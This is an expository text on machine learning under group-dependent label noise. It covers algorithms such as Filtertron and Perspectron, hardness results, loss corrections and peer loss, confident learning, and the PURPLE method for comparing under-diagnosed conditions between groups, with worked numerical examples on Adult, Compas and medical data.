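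### The LeakyRelu loss

The methods build on LeakyRelu, the loss that suits a single known noise rate. It adds 1 − λ per unit of distance from the boundary when the prediction disagrees with the recorded label, and subtracts λ per unit when they agree. The learner sets λ slightly above the noise bound, and the loss is convex if λ is at most one half. LeakyRelu fails under uneven noise when applied to everyone at once, because correct decisions about people with cleaner labels lower the loss too much.

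### A game between two players

Chen and colleagues describe learning as a game between two players. The first player picks a linear classifier. The second then weights the population, giving each kind of person a weight of zero or more, with an average weight of 1. The first player tries to minimize the weighted average of the LeakyRelu loss, while the second tries to maximize it.

If the true labels follow a linear rule, that rule does well against every weighting because its loss is negative for every kind of person. For each kind, the recorded labels disagree with the rule at a rate no higher than the noise bound, which is less than λ. If a rule misclassifies some kind of person, the second player can beat it by putting all the weight on that kind. With a noise bound of 0.4, at least 60% of those people's recorded labels disagree with the rule, so its loss is positive.

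This second player would protect every minority, however small, but no program can implement it. There are far too many weightings to search, and the best one may put all its weight on people so rare that the data include none of them.

Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the second player to bands. A band is everyone within a certain distance of the current boundary, on either side, and it must contain a minimum share of the population. Bands differ only in width, so a program can sort the records by distance and try every band.

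### Filtertron step by step

Filtertron is the resulting algorithm. In the steps below, η is the noise bound and ε is a small allowance that the user chooses.

1. Start from any weights whose overall length is at most 1, and set some records aside for testing.
2. Measure how often the current rule disagrees with the recorded labels in the test set. If the rate is below η + ε/2, stop and return the rule.
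3. Otherwise, compute the average LeakyRelu loss in every large enough band of the training data, and pick the band where it is highest.
4. Take a small step in the direction that lowers the loss in that band fastest, shrink the weights back to length 1 if they have grown longer, and return to step 2.

An invented population of 1,000 people, with a noise bound of 0.4 and λ of 0.41, shows what the bands achieve. The current rule misclassifies 500 people near the boundary and correctly classifies the other 500, including 100 people with correct labels.

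| People | Rule is | Noise rate | Distance | Labels that disagree with the rule | Loss per person | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.1 | 60% | 0.019 | 9.5 |
| 400 | right | 0.4 | 0.5 | 40% | −0.005 | −2.0 |
| 100 | right | 0 | 0.5 | 0% | −0.205 | −20.5 |

The loss over the whole population is −13, which looks fine even though the rule misclassifies half the people. The 100 people with correct labels are far from the boundary, and their strongly negative loss outweighs the positive loss from the misclassified people. The band within 0.1 of the boundary contains only the 500 misclassified people, so its loss is positive. Filtertron picks this band and corrects the weights using only those 500 people.

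If a rule's error rate exceeds λ by more than a small allowance, at least one large enough band around its boundary has a non-negative LeakyRelu loss. LeakyRelu weights people in proportion to their distance from the boundary, but a suitable average over bands of different widths cancels this weighting and leaves the plain error rate. The allowance covers people in bands too small to check. The algorithm could therefore stop once the loss is negative in every large enough band, although as written it checks the error rate directly.

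The impossibility theorem for convex losses doesn't apply to Filtertron, because the theorem requires a fixed loss and Filtertron changes its loss whenever the boundary moves. The highest loss over all bands is not a convex function of the weights, but Chen and colleagues prove that gradient descent still doesn't get stuck. In the chosen band, the current rule has a loss of about zero or more, while the true rule has a negative loss. The loss within a single band is convex, so the downhill direction also points towards the true rule's weights. The learner can take only a limited number of such steps before it finds a good rule.

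### What the guarantee covers

Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, Filtertron returns a rule whose error on the recorded labels is at most η + ε. The proof assumes a margin γ, so that nobody lies within distance γ of the true boundary once the features are scaled to length at most 1. A slower variant works without a margin.

Diakonikolas and colleagues had already achieved the same error in 2019 with a more complicated classifier. Their method minimises the LeakyRelu loss over everyone, keeps the predictions only for people far from the boundary, and repeats the process on the rest. This produces a list of linear rules for different parts of the population. Filtertron produces a single set of weights, which is easier to explain to a rejected loan applicant.

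A classifier with an error of η + ε on the recorded labels can have an error of up to 2η + ε against the true rule. When the noise bound η is 40%, that limit is more than 80%, so this general conversion gives no useful guarantee about the true labels.

The Adult experiment didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The proof allows for 145/(γ²ε²) steps, which is 3,625 even with the largest allowance that Chen and colleagues tried, 0.2, and the largest possible margin. They ran 2,000. More seriously, the features in Adult leave many people's incomes uncertain, which pushes the noise bound close to one half, the error rate of guessing.

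### Why a better guarantee is hard to get

If most people's labels are nearly correct, the best linear classifier may have an error far below the noise bound. A learner with unlimited computing power could find a classifier almost as good from a reasonable amount of data, but doing so in a reasonable time is difficult.

Most of the evidence concerns statistical query algorithms. These use slightly inexact averages over the population, such as the average recorded label among people with a degree, and never use individual records. Nearly all known learning methods fit this description, including gradient descent, which needs only an average slope at each step.

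Chen and colleagues proved that a statistical query algorithm needs an impractical number of queries (more than any polynomial in the number of features) to get arbitrarily close to the best linear classifier's error in every case. But in their hard cases the best error was already about half the noise bound, so the proof didn't rule out an efficient algorithm that guarantees, say, three times the best error.

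Diakonikolas and Kane (2020) showed in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that efficient statistical query algorithms cannot guarantee an error below some constant fraction of the noise bound, even when the best linear classifier makes almost no mistakes. Nasser and Tiegel (2022) then showed in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that these algorithms cannot guarantee any error below the noise bound itself, so Filtertron's guarantee is essentially the best possible for them.

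Nasser and Tiegel's result holds even if every person's noise rate is either zero or η. The Adult experiment has the same pattern, with a rate of zero in the target group and a single higher rate for everyone else. But in the hard cases the overwhelming majority of people have correct labels, whereas in Adult a minority did.

These results apply only to statistical query algorithms. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm of any kind can guarantee an error below a constant fraction of the noise bound, provided that a problem called Learning with Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. That problem is to solve a large system of linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors.

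All these results describe the worst case, in which the features may follow any pattern. Learning gets much easier if the features follow a bell curve or something similar. For such features, *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) gave a simple method that comes as close to the true rule as the user likes. It runs gradient descent on a smoothed count of mistakes. This function isn't convex, but wherever its slope is nearly zero, the weights are close to the true ones.

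That method requires the true boundary to pass through the centre of the data, so if the features are bell-shaped, half the population must be positive. For other boundaries, Diakonikolas and colleagues showed in 2021 that learning takes more computation as positives (or negatives) become rarer, and that statistical query algorithms cannot avoid this. Neither method's assumptions fit Adult well, since fewer than a quarter of the people in it are high earners and many of its features are categories such as occupation.

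### Fewer records for the same error

Filtertron needs a lot of data, partly because each step uses only the records in one band and the proof assumes fresh records for every step. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' method, the Perspectron (2025), removes the bands. It gives each record a weight of

1 / (distance from the current boundary + γ),

so that people near the boundary count for more and nobody drops out entirely.

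If the weight were exactly 1/distance, it would cancel the distance in the LeakyRelu loss, and the average loss would be the error rate minus λ. In the example above, the loss over the whole population would be 0.46 − 0.41 = 0.05, which is positive, so there would be no need to search for a bad band. Adding γ keeps someone right next to the boundary from getting an enormous weight. With γ at 0.05, the weighted loss in the example is still positive.

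The error guarantee is still η + ε. The last column of the table applies the published growth rates to a margin of 0.1 and an allowance of 0.05. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so the numbers are useful only for comparing the methods.

| Method | Growth in the number of records | Relative number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2019 | 1/(γ³ε⁵) | 3.2 billion |
| Filtertron | 1/(γ⁴ε⁵) | 32 billion |
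| Filtertron with a faster search for the weights | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 80 million |
| Perspectron | 1/(γ²ε²) | 40,000 |

The last rate equals the best known rate for efficient methods under uniform noise. A learner that tolerates uneven noise therefore doesn't need noticeably more data than one that relies on a single noise rate, at least when there is a margin.

### Testing the noise assumption

All these guarantees assume that no group's noise rate exceeds the bound, which a developer usually can't check. Goel, Klivans and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm that tests such an assumption on the training data in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025). The algorithm either rejects the data or returns a classifier, along with a certificate that the classifier's error is close to that of the best linear classifier. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell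 curve in every direction) and the noise rate stays below a bound under one half, the algorithm accepts the data with high probability.

The test starts with a candidate classifier and divides the feature space into thin strips parallel to the classifier's boundary. Within each strip, it compares averages of products of features with the values that a Gaussian distribution would give. The algorithm uses these comparisons to bound how many people any other linear rule could classify differently from the candidate, so it doesn't have to try every rule.

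The noise bound must be strictly below one half. If every label is a coin flip, learning is trivial because all classifiers are equally good. But Goel and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, certifying that they are equally good would be extremely slow, because the data look the same as data with a well-hidden pattern.

The algorithm applies only to boundaries through the centre of the data. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues extended the idea to other boundaries, still with Gaussian features, in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026). One of their tests, which resembles the second player in Chen and colleagues' game, weights people by the square of a polynomial in their features and checks that the candidate still agrees with the recorded labels about as often as the noise bound requires. Polynomials can single out many more kinds of people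 than bands can.

However, the running time grows roughly as the number of features raised to a power of 1/(1 − 2η)² or more. At a noise bound of η = 40%, the power is about 25, ignoring constants and logarithms, which makes the method hopelessly slow in practice. The paper gives evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid this kind of growth.

Acceptance would be weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because the certificate compares the candidate with the best linear classifier on the recorded labels. If the records miss most of a minority's positives, that classifier may be wrong about the minority, and the candidate can still be certified. A rejection is also hard to interpret, because it may be due to the features rather than the noise. Census data would probably be rejected because of its features alone.

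### How many people the guarantee lets a classifier miss

Suppose, generously, that a linear rule predicts every true label in Adult perfectly. African Americans, 9.6% of the people in the data, have correct labels, and everyone else has a noise rate of 40%. The perfect rule then disagrees with

0.904 × 0.4 = 36.2%

of the recorded labels. Filtertron's guarantee allows an error of 40% plus ε, so a classifier can make extra mistakes about 3.8% of the population even if ε is zero. High-earning African Americans are only 1.2%. A classifier could miss all of them, be right about everyone else, and have an error of 37.4%, well within the guarantee.

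| Noise rate outside the group | Error of the perfect rule | Room below the noise bound | High-earning African Americans it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 80% |
| 20% | 18.1% | 1.9% | all |
| 30% | 27.1% | 2.9% | all |
| 40% | 36.2% | 3.8% | all |

The room for error is always the noise bound times the group's share of the population, so at a bound of 40%, a classifier may misclassify 40% of a group with perfect labels, whatever the group's size. High earners make up less than 20% of each of the three target groups, so the guarantee would allow a classifier to miss every high earner in any of these groups.

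Filtertron's stopping rule is just as lenient. At 40% noise outside the African American group, predicting "low" for everyone disagrees with 41.9% of the recorded labels. With an allowance of 0.05, the smallest that Chen and colleagues tried on Adult, the algorithm stops once the error falls below 42.5%, so it would accept a classifier that identifies no high earners.

The same thing happens in the worked example with degrees, where logistic regression rejected every minority member with a degree. That rule disagrees with 39% of the recorded labels, which is below the noise bound. The bound is 44% because 44% of the majority's degree holders have a recorded label of "low". If Filtertron started from logistic regression's weights, it would stop immediately without changing them.

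Even a guarantee that a classifier's error rate is within ε of the best linear classifier's would protect African American high earners only if ε were well below 1.2%. If ε were 0.5%, the classifier could still misclassify about four in ten of them.

The improvement on Adult is therefore an experimental finding that the theory does not explain. One plausible reason is that a linear rule with shrunken weights leaves many high-earning African Americans just below the threshold. They would then fall into the narrow bands that Filtertron concentrates on, where their correct labels would shift the rule more consistently than the noisy labels around them. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, though it would be fairly easy to do by recording who is in the chosen band at each step.

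If group membership is available, the second player could be allowed to choose bands within a single group. The proof would still work and would limit each group's error to about η + ε. But that still allows 40% error among African Americans, which is no improvement. To protect a group with correct labels, the learner would need a lower λ for that group, and setting it requires estimating the group's noise rate.

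### Why random forests did about as well

The random forest found about as many of the target group's high earners as Filtertron, even though it has no special way of handling noise. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a person's features, then predicts from the labels of the training records that had the same results. Once a tree has separated African Americans from everyone else, the noisy labels no longer affect its predictions for them.

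The noise makes a decision tree more likely to separate people by race. A tree is built from the questions that best separate recorded high earners from recorded low earners. The noise widens the recorded income gap between African Americans and everyone else, so a question about race becomes much more useful for predicting the labels.

The remaining noise mostly harms the people whose own labels are noisy. If 25 low earners end up in the same leaf of a tree and each label has a 40% chance of being wrong, there is about a 15% chance that most of them are labeled "high". Averaging over many trees reduces such errors. These errors don't occur among people with correct labels.

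The forest has no guarantee like Filtertron's. Its decisions are also difficult to explain to the people they affect, since the trees trained on the Adult dataset could be up to 20 splits deep.

Chen and colleagues combine the two approaches in a distillation procedure, which takes any accurate classifier as a teacher and trains a linear rule to match it. The second player considers only people about whom the teacher and the linear rule disagree. If the teacher is more accurate overall, the linear rule must be wrong about most of the recorded labels in that region, which gives Filtertron errors to correct. The procedure works even if the noise bound is 49% and the teacher's error is 1%. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the procedure starts with an accurate classifier instead of having to find one.

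The final rule's error exceeds the teacher's by at most ε, as long as the true labels follow a linear rule. But this bound also applies only to the population as a whole, so with an ε of 1.2%, the final rule could misclassify every high-earning African American and still meet it. The Adult experiment didn't include distillation, and it is unclear whether a linear rule trained this way would find as many of them as the forest did.

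## Estimating each group's noise rate and correcting for it

A developer who knows that the records miss 30% of a group's high earners can correct a classifier for this without knowing which people are mislabeled. In principle, the same correction repairs the harm from both noise in the majority's labels and a minority's missing positives. But it requires each group's noise rates, which developers can't determine from the recorded labels alone. They need additional data or an assumption.

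### Changing the loss to cancel the errors

Natarajan and colleagues showed how to replace the loss on each record with a corrected one. Its average over the noisy labels equals the average of the original loss over the true labels. Wang and colleagues use the same formula with a separate pair of rates for each group. For a given score, write L₊ for the loss if the label is "high" and L₋ for the loss if it is "low". The corrected losses C₊ and C₋ must average out to L₊ for true high earners and to L₋ for true low earners:

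(1 − a)C₊ + aC₋ = L₊

bC₊ + (1 − b)C₋ = L₋

As before, a is the share of true high earners recorded as low and b the share of true low earners recorded as high. The solution is

C₊ = [(1 − b)L₊ − aL₋] / (1 − a − b)

C₋ = [(1 − a)L₋ − bL₊] / (1 − a − b).

Suppose that 30% of high earners are recorded as low earners (a = 0.3), that no low earners are recorded as high (b = 0), and that 600 of 1,000 people with the same features are high earners. The records then list 420 people as high earners and 580 as low. Under the corrected loss, each of the 420 counts as about 1.43 high earners and −0.43 low earners, so together they count as 600 high earners and −180 low earners. Adding the 580 recorded low earners gives the true numbers, 600 high and 400 low. The best score for these people is then 0.6, instead of the 0.42 it would be without the correction.

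The correction also works in the example with degrees, where 40% of the majority's labels are wrong and logistic regression rejects every minority member with a degree. With the correct noise rate for each group and enough data, the model recovers its original weights, and minority degree holders get a score of 0.80 instead of 0.24. Using the average noise rate of 36% for everyone would not work, because the correction would treat minority degree holders, 80% of whom are labeled "high", as if 157% of them were high earners.

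### The price in data

Changing one recorded label changes the corrected loss 1/(1 − a − b) times as much as it changes the original loss. The variance therefore grows with the square of that factor, without limit as a + b approaches 1. The table shows how many records it takes, when the noise rates are known, to estimate that 60% of people of a given type are high earners with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

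| a | b | 1 − a − b | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 96 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 199 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 621 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2,496 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 9,996 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | about 250,000 |

If 40% of the labels for African Americans in the Adult dataset were wrong, it would have enough records to estimate the error rate for one or two groups, but not for every combination of job and education.

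With few records, the correction can also produce impossible numbers. If 8 out of 10 similar people have a recorded label of "high" and a is 0.3, the corrected count of high earners is 11.4 out of 10. The corrected log loss then has no minimum, and training pushes the score towards 1 until regularisation stops it. This helps explain Liu's finding that standard corrections can do harm when a kind of person is rare.

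Errors in the estimated rates matter too, but a rough estimate can still be useful. If a is 0.3, making no correction moves the cut-off for the true probability from 0.5 to 0.71. Correcting with an estimate of 0.2 gives a cut-off of 0.57, and correcting with an estimate of 0.4 gives 0.43.

### Peer loss

Wang and colleagues' other method, group-weighted peer loss, mainly needs one number per group, 1 − a − b, instead of two separate rates. For each record it computes

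loss(prediction for person 1, label of person 1) − α × loss(prediction for person 2, label of person 3)

and divides the result by the group's value of 1 − a − b. Persons 2 and 3 are random members of the same group. Since they are different people, the subtracted part measures how well the predictions match the labels by chance.

In a group where half the members are positive and 30% of all labels are flipped, a perfect classifier's predictions differ from people's own labels 30% of the time and from other people's labels 50% of the time. If the loss simply counts mistakes and α is 1, the peer loss is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and dividing by 0.4 gives −0.5. Correct labels would give the same value, 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. A classifier that predicts "positive" for everyone gets zero in both cases.

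Wang and colleagues prove this equivalence only for groups in which half the examples are positive. For other groups, the right α depends on the true share of positives, which the developer doesn't know. Wang and colleagues choose α by trying values on held-out data, and 0.3 worked best on the Adult dataset.

### Correcting the fairness constraint

A fairness constraint on noisy labels needs its own correction. Wang and colleagues replace the recorded true positive rate with

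(1 − a) × recorded true positive rate + a × recorded false positive rate.

This formula comes from the faulty lemma behind their theorem on equalized odds, and it can move the true positive rate in the wrong direction. In the group just described, a perfect classifier has a recorded true positive rate of 70% and a recorded false positive rate of 30%. The formula gives a corrected true positive rate of 58%, but the actual rate is 100%. Their constraint for peer loss relies on the same lemma.

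A correct version follows from the reasoning behind the corrected loss, provided that errors depend only on the group and the true label. Let u be the share of the group with a positive prediction and a positive record, v the share with a positive prediction and a negative record, and p the share with a positive record. Then

true positive rate = [(1 − b)u − bv] / (p − b).

For the perfect classifier, u is 0.35, v is 0.15 and p is 0.5, and the formula gives 100%.

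Wang and colleagues tested both methods with the corrected constraints on the high-noise data described earlier. Each cell shows the largest gap between groups in true or false positive rates, in percentage points, followed by accuracy in percent.

| Data and groups | No correction | Corrected loss, known rates | Corrected loss, estimated rates | Peer loss, known rates | Peer loss, estimated rates |
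|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 8.4 / 76.1 | 1.5 / 81.2 | 1.4 / 76.0 | 1.2 / 77.0 | 1.7 / 75.1 |
| Compas arrests, race | 3.0 / 60.7 | 0.5 / 61.7 | 0.4 / 62.3 | 1.8 / 63.8 | 1.1 / 65.3 |
| Compas arrests, race and sex | 12.9 / 53.7 | 0.9 / 65.7 | 2.5 / 58.8 | 1.4 / 60.3 | 1.4 / 57.6 |
| Compas violent crime, race and sex | 7.2 / 52.2 | 4.8 / 53.1 | 7.8 / 55.4 | 2.1 / 55.6 | 0.7 / 52.7 |
| German loans, sex | 2.7 / 70.5 | 11.8 / 68.5 | 11.1 / 71.5 | 0.0 / 70.0 | 1.6 / 70.5 |
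| Law students, race | 2.7 / 90.2 | 0.4 / 90.3 | 2.0 / 89.9 | 0.0 / 90.3 | 0.6 / 90.3 |

The gaps mostly shrink, but a small gap is weak evidence on its own, because a classifier that predicts the same thing for everyone has no gap. On Adult, neither method with estimated rates was more accurate than predicting "low" for everyone, which is right about 76% of the time. In the German data, 70% of borrowers are good risks, so approving every applicant would also give no gap and about 70% accuracy. The corrected loss did badly there, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the dataset's small size of 1,000 people.

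A milder test on Adult is more convincing. Wang and colleagues flipped 10% to 40% of women's labels and none of men's, and accuracy stayed above 79%. Peer loss narrowed the gap at every noise rate, from 3.8–7.2 points to 1.2–3.1 points. The corrected loss narrowed it only at 30% and 40%. None of these experiments combined a corrected loss with an uncorrected constraint, so it is unclear what the faulty constraint contributed.

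For group sufficiency, Zhang and colleagues propose a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss that penalises a score if group membership still helps to predict the true label once the score is known. Across eight datasets, it reduced the sufficiency gap, the difference between groups in what the same score means, by 7.2% at best.

### Checking a small sample

A developer can sometimes get the rates from linked records, as with the survey data on benefits. Otherwise, the most direct way is to check some labels by hand, but this takes a lot of work for small groups. If the records miss 30% of a group's high earners, a developer needs about 84 true high earners from that group to estimate this rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. In Adult, finding that many would mean checking about 670 African Americans chosen at random, or about 7,000 people chosen at random from the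 whole dataset.

Tjandra and Wiens use a checked sample to learn which kinds of labels tend to be wrong, so they don't have to assume that errors depend only on the group and the true label. In a hospital, for instance, an expert could check the labels of some patients by reading their full charts. Tjandra and Wiens then train two neural networks. One predicts the true label from the features. The other uses the features and the recorded label to estimate the probability that the recorded label is right.

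Both networks train first on the checked records and then on all the data, with each unchecked record weighted by the estimated probability that its label is right. This weighting alone would reduce the influence of groups with many doubtful labels, so the method divides each group's weight by its estimated share of correct labels.

Tjandra and Wiens added noise to five prediction tasks, including two on intensive-care patients. For acute respiratory failure, their method scored 0.84 on a measure that combines predictive performance with equality between groups, compared with 0.81 for the best alternative. In tests with 20% noise in the majority and 40% in the minority, it continued to perform well with checked samples as small as about 3% of the training data. It performed worse when nearly all the checked records came from one group.

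The noise in these tests was unusually easy to learn, because the features completely determined which labels were wrong. When the features don't explain which positives are missing, the weighting corrects only part of the error. Suppose that 100 out of 200 women with the same features have a disease and that doctors diagnose 60 of them. All 60 positive labels are right, and each of the 140 negative labels is right with probability 100/140. Weighting each label by its probability of being right gives totals of 60 sick women and 100 healthy ones, which implies a risk of 37.5%. This is closer than the 30% in the records to the true risk of 50%, but still too low. Raising the whole group's weight doesn't change the ratio. The corrected loss would recover the 50%, because it also adds the missing positives back.

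### Looking for labels that a model contradicts

If nobody has checked any labels, a developer can look for those that a model confidently contradicts. This is the idea behind confident learning, which Wang and colleagues used to estimate their noise rates. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, run the procedure separately in each group:

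1. Train a classifier on part of the group's recorded labels and use it to score the other members. Repeat this until everyone has a score.
2. Compute the average score of the recorded positives and the average score of the recorded negatives.
3. Flag every recorded negative whose score is at least the positives' average, and every recorded positive whose score is at most the negatives' average.
4. Remove the flagged records.

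*Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2025), by the same authors, extends the method by sending flagged records to people for review instead of removing them, so the group with the noisier labels doesn't lose records.

The simulated population had 10,000 people, 30% of them in a disadvantaged minority. In one version, the records wrongly listed 40% of the minority's positives as negatives. The decoupled method, which fits a separate classifier to each group, found 82% of the minority's wrong labels. Ordinary confident learning, which fits one classifier to everyone, found 22%. In the majority, the two methods found 76% and 72% of the wrong labels, respectively. However, the simulation favours separate classifiers because the features that identify positives are almost entirely different in the two groups.

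In 2023, Li and colleagues also tested the decoupled method on real posts that people had labelled as hate speech or not. Each post has an ordinary label from a single question and a more careful one built from eight questions. The groups were posts about young adults and posts about seniors. The decoupled method found more of the wrong labels than ordinary confident learning, with about the same share of false alarms.

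False alarms are a serious problem when the features leave the true label uncertain. In the degree example, 80% of the 225 majority members with a degree and 5% of the 675 without one are high earners. Even with perfect labels, confident learning flags the 45 low earners who have a degree and the roughly 34 high earners who don't. From these flags it would estimate that the records miss 20% of high earners and wrongly list 5% of low earners as high. A loss corrected with these rates would treat everyone with a degree as a high earner and everyone without one as a low earner.

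This may be why correction did harm when Wang and colleagues applied it to the Adult data without adding noise. With estimated rates, the corrected loss reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0% and widened the gap between women and men from 0.5 to 3.5 points. In the Compas arrest data, it narrowed the gap from 4.5 to 2.9 points and reduced accuracy by less. Some of the original labels may really be wrong, but we can't tell how many from these results.

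The proofs in the 2025 paper require that fewer than half of each group's positives are mislabeled, and fewer than half of its negatives. The survey data on unemployment insurance do not meet this condition for Hispanic recipients. Also, no method can find every wrong label if people with identical features have different true labels, because the data then provide no way to tell a wrong label from a correct label for an unusual person.

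### Adding noise to the cleaner labels

If the harm comes from uneven noise, a developer can also add noise to the cleaner labels until the rates match, which is enough to prevent the failure in the degree example. In the Adult experiment with 40% noise outside the group, flipping 40% of African Americans' labels would raise their recorded share of high earners from 12.5% to 42.5%. The recorded share among everyone else is 45%, so most of the artificial gap would disappear.

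Adding random errors to a group's labels can offset one-sided noise. Suppose again that the records miss 30% of a group's high earners and contain no false ones. The developer picks 23% of the group's recorded low earners at random and relabels them "high". About 23% of true high earners and 23% of true low earners then have wrong labels. This noise is symmetric, so it doesn't change the best decision at a cut-off of one half. Among 1,000 people with a true probability of 0.6, the number with a recorded "high" rises from 420 to about 554, and an unlimited learner now correctly predicts "high".

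Balancing changes only the labels, so it works with ordinary training software. Once the noise rates a and b match across groups, a classifier that satisfies group sufficiency on the recorded labels also satisfies it on the true labels. Equal true positive rates on the recorded labels may not carry over to the true ones.

Flipping labels loses information. Flipping 40% of a small group's correct labels raises the number of records needed in the first row of the earlier table from 96 to about 2,500, and a small group is unlikely to have that many. The scores also stop being accurate probabilities, so any cut-off other than one half needs adjusting. A developer who knows the rates well enough to balance them exactly could use the corrected loss instead, which keeps the original labels and usually loses less information.

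### When developers cannot use group membership

All these group-specific corrections require the developer to know who belongs to which group, and the law can restrict that information. American fair-lending rules, for instance, generally bar lenders from asking applicants for non-mortgage consumer loans about their race. European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin and health. Removing such data protects privacy but also prevents anyone from measuring or correcting a difference in noise rates between groups.

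The corrected loss needs each person's group only during training, to choose the right noise rates, and the finished classifier can make decisions without it. In the earlier example of 100 people from two groups with identical features, the corrected loss restores the true count of 55 high earners and the correct prediction of "high", even though the classifier isn't given anyone's group. But setting a different cut-off for each group requires knowing everyone's group at the moment of decision, which makes a practical difference. A developer would have to settle for each case whether a law that forbids one use of group membership also forbids the other.

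Even where the law allows it, suitable data are scarce. Li and colleagues write that few datasets include ordinary labels, more reliable labels and group membership, because of privacy concerns, fear of liability and the cost of careful labelling. Wang and colleagues warn that developers may be tempted to use noise corrections to make a model merely look fair. "Correcting" accurate labels can increase inequality, as the Adult result suggests.

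### Comparing groups without knowing how many cases are missing

Sometimes it is enough to know how much more common a condition is in one group than in another. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson, 2024) presents PURPLE, a method for estimating this. Doctors correctly diagnose only about a quarter of cases of partner violence, and this share varies between racial groups.

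PURPLE assumes that there are no false diagnoses, that doctors are equally likely to record every true case within a group, and that patients with the same symptoms have the same risk whichever group they belong to. Under these assumptions,

recorded probability = true probability given the symptoms × share of the group's cases that doctors record.

The true probability depends only on symptoms, and the recorded share depends only on the group, so a model can estimate how each varies. It cannot determine their overall scale, because doubling one and halving the other would produce the same records. But PURPLE divides the average estimated risk in one group by the average in another, which cancels the unknown scaling factor.

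In an invented example, 10% of patients in group A and 20% in group B arrive with certain injuries.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed, among patients with the injuries | 20% | 10% |
| Diagnosed, among patients without them | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Diagnosed, overall | 4.25% | 3% |

The violence appears more common in A in the records. But patients in A are diagnosed twice as often as patients in B with the same symptoms, and PURPLE attributes this gap entirely to doctors missing more cases in B. After correcting for the missed cases, PURPLE estimates that the violence is 1.41 times as common in B as in A, because more patients in B have the injuries.

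Shanmugam and colleagues applied PURPLE to 293,297 emergency visits at a Boston hospital and to a national sample of 33.1 million visits. They found higher rates of partner violence among patients who were on Medicaid, not legally married or not white, and among those from poorer areas or metropolitan counties. The estimates for race were imprecise in the Boston data. The corrected rates of partner violence fell as income rose, while the uncorrected diagnoses showed no consistent trend. The corrected pattern agrees with earlier research. The results describe only people who go to an emergency department.

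PURPLE can also help with classification. It ranks patients correctly by risk even if its estimates are all off by the same factor, so a programme with room for 3% of patients could use it to choose them. Acting on every risk above 50% would require knowing that factor. If the assumptions hold, checking records in one group would be enough to find it for all groups.

The weakest assumption is that people with the same symptoms have equal risk regardless of group. If a woman and a man arrive with the same injuries, partner violence is more likely to be the cause for the woman. In an earlier version of the work, *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, Shanmugam and Pierson (2021) argue that PURPLE is still useful if the more affected group also has the higher risk at the same symptoms, because it would then correctly identify which group is more affected and only understate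 the difference.

The example shows that this is too optimistic. Both of the following explanations fit its records perfectly.

| Explanation | Cases recorded in A | Cases recorded in B | True rate in A | True rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same symptoms, same risk | 50% | 25% | 8.5% | 12% |
| Doctors equally thorough in both groups | 25% | 25% | 17% | 12% |

In the second row, A is the more affected group and has twice the risk at the same symptoms, as Shanmugam and Pierson require. PURPLE would still estimate that the violence is more common in B. As they predict, it underestimates the ratio of A's prevalence to B's, but here the error is large enough to reverse the order of the groups.

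### Rare or under-recorded

Shanmugam and Pierson suggest two checks on the assumptions. One compares PURPLE's fit with that of a model that lets symptoms mean different things in each group. The other tests whether the predicted diagnosis rates are accurate within each group. These checks can expose some mistakes, but both explanations in the table would pass because they predict the same diagnoses. Shanmugam and Pierson note that, without further assumptions, we can't tell whether a condition is truly rare or just underreported.

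More records of the same kind wouldn't narrow this down. In the example, even if there are no false diagnoses and doctors miss cases at random within each group, they could be recording anywhere from a fifth to all of the cases in A, and anywhere from a tenth to all of those in B. The violence could therefore be seven times as common in B as in A, or the reverse.

Other methods rely on different assumptions. Some assume that certain symptoms always mean the condition is present, so the share of patients with those symptoms who have no diagnosis gives the rate of missing cases. Shanmugam and colleagues consider this unrealistic for most illnesses, since few symptoms have only one possible cause. A developer could also assume that the condition is equally common in both groups, which is also consistent with the records and would mean that the whole recorded difference is label noise.

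Reviewers could distinguish between the two explanations in the table by checking some of the patients without a diagnosis. Among 500 such patients from group A, they would expect to find about 22 missed cases if the first explanation is right and about 67 if the second is. But they would need to interview the patients as well as read their charts, because violence that a patient never disclosed won't be in the chart.
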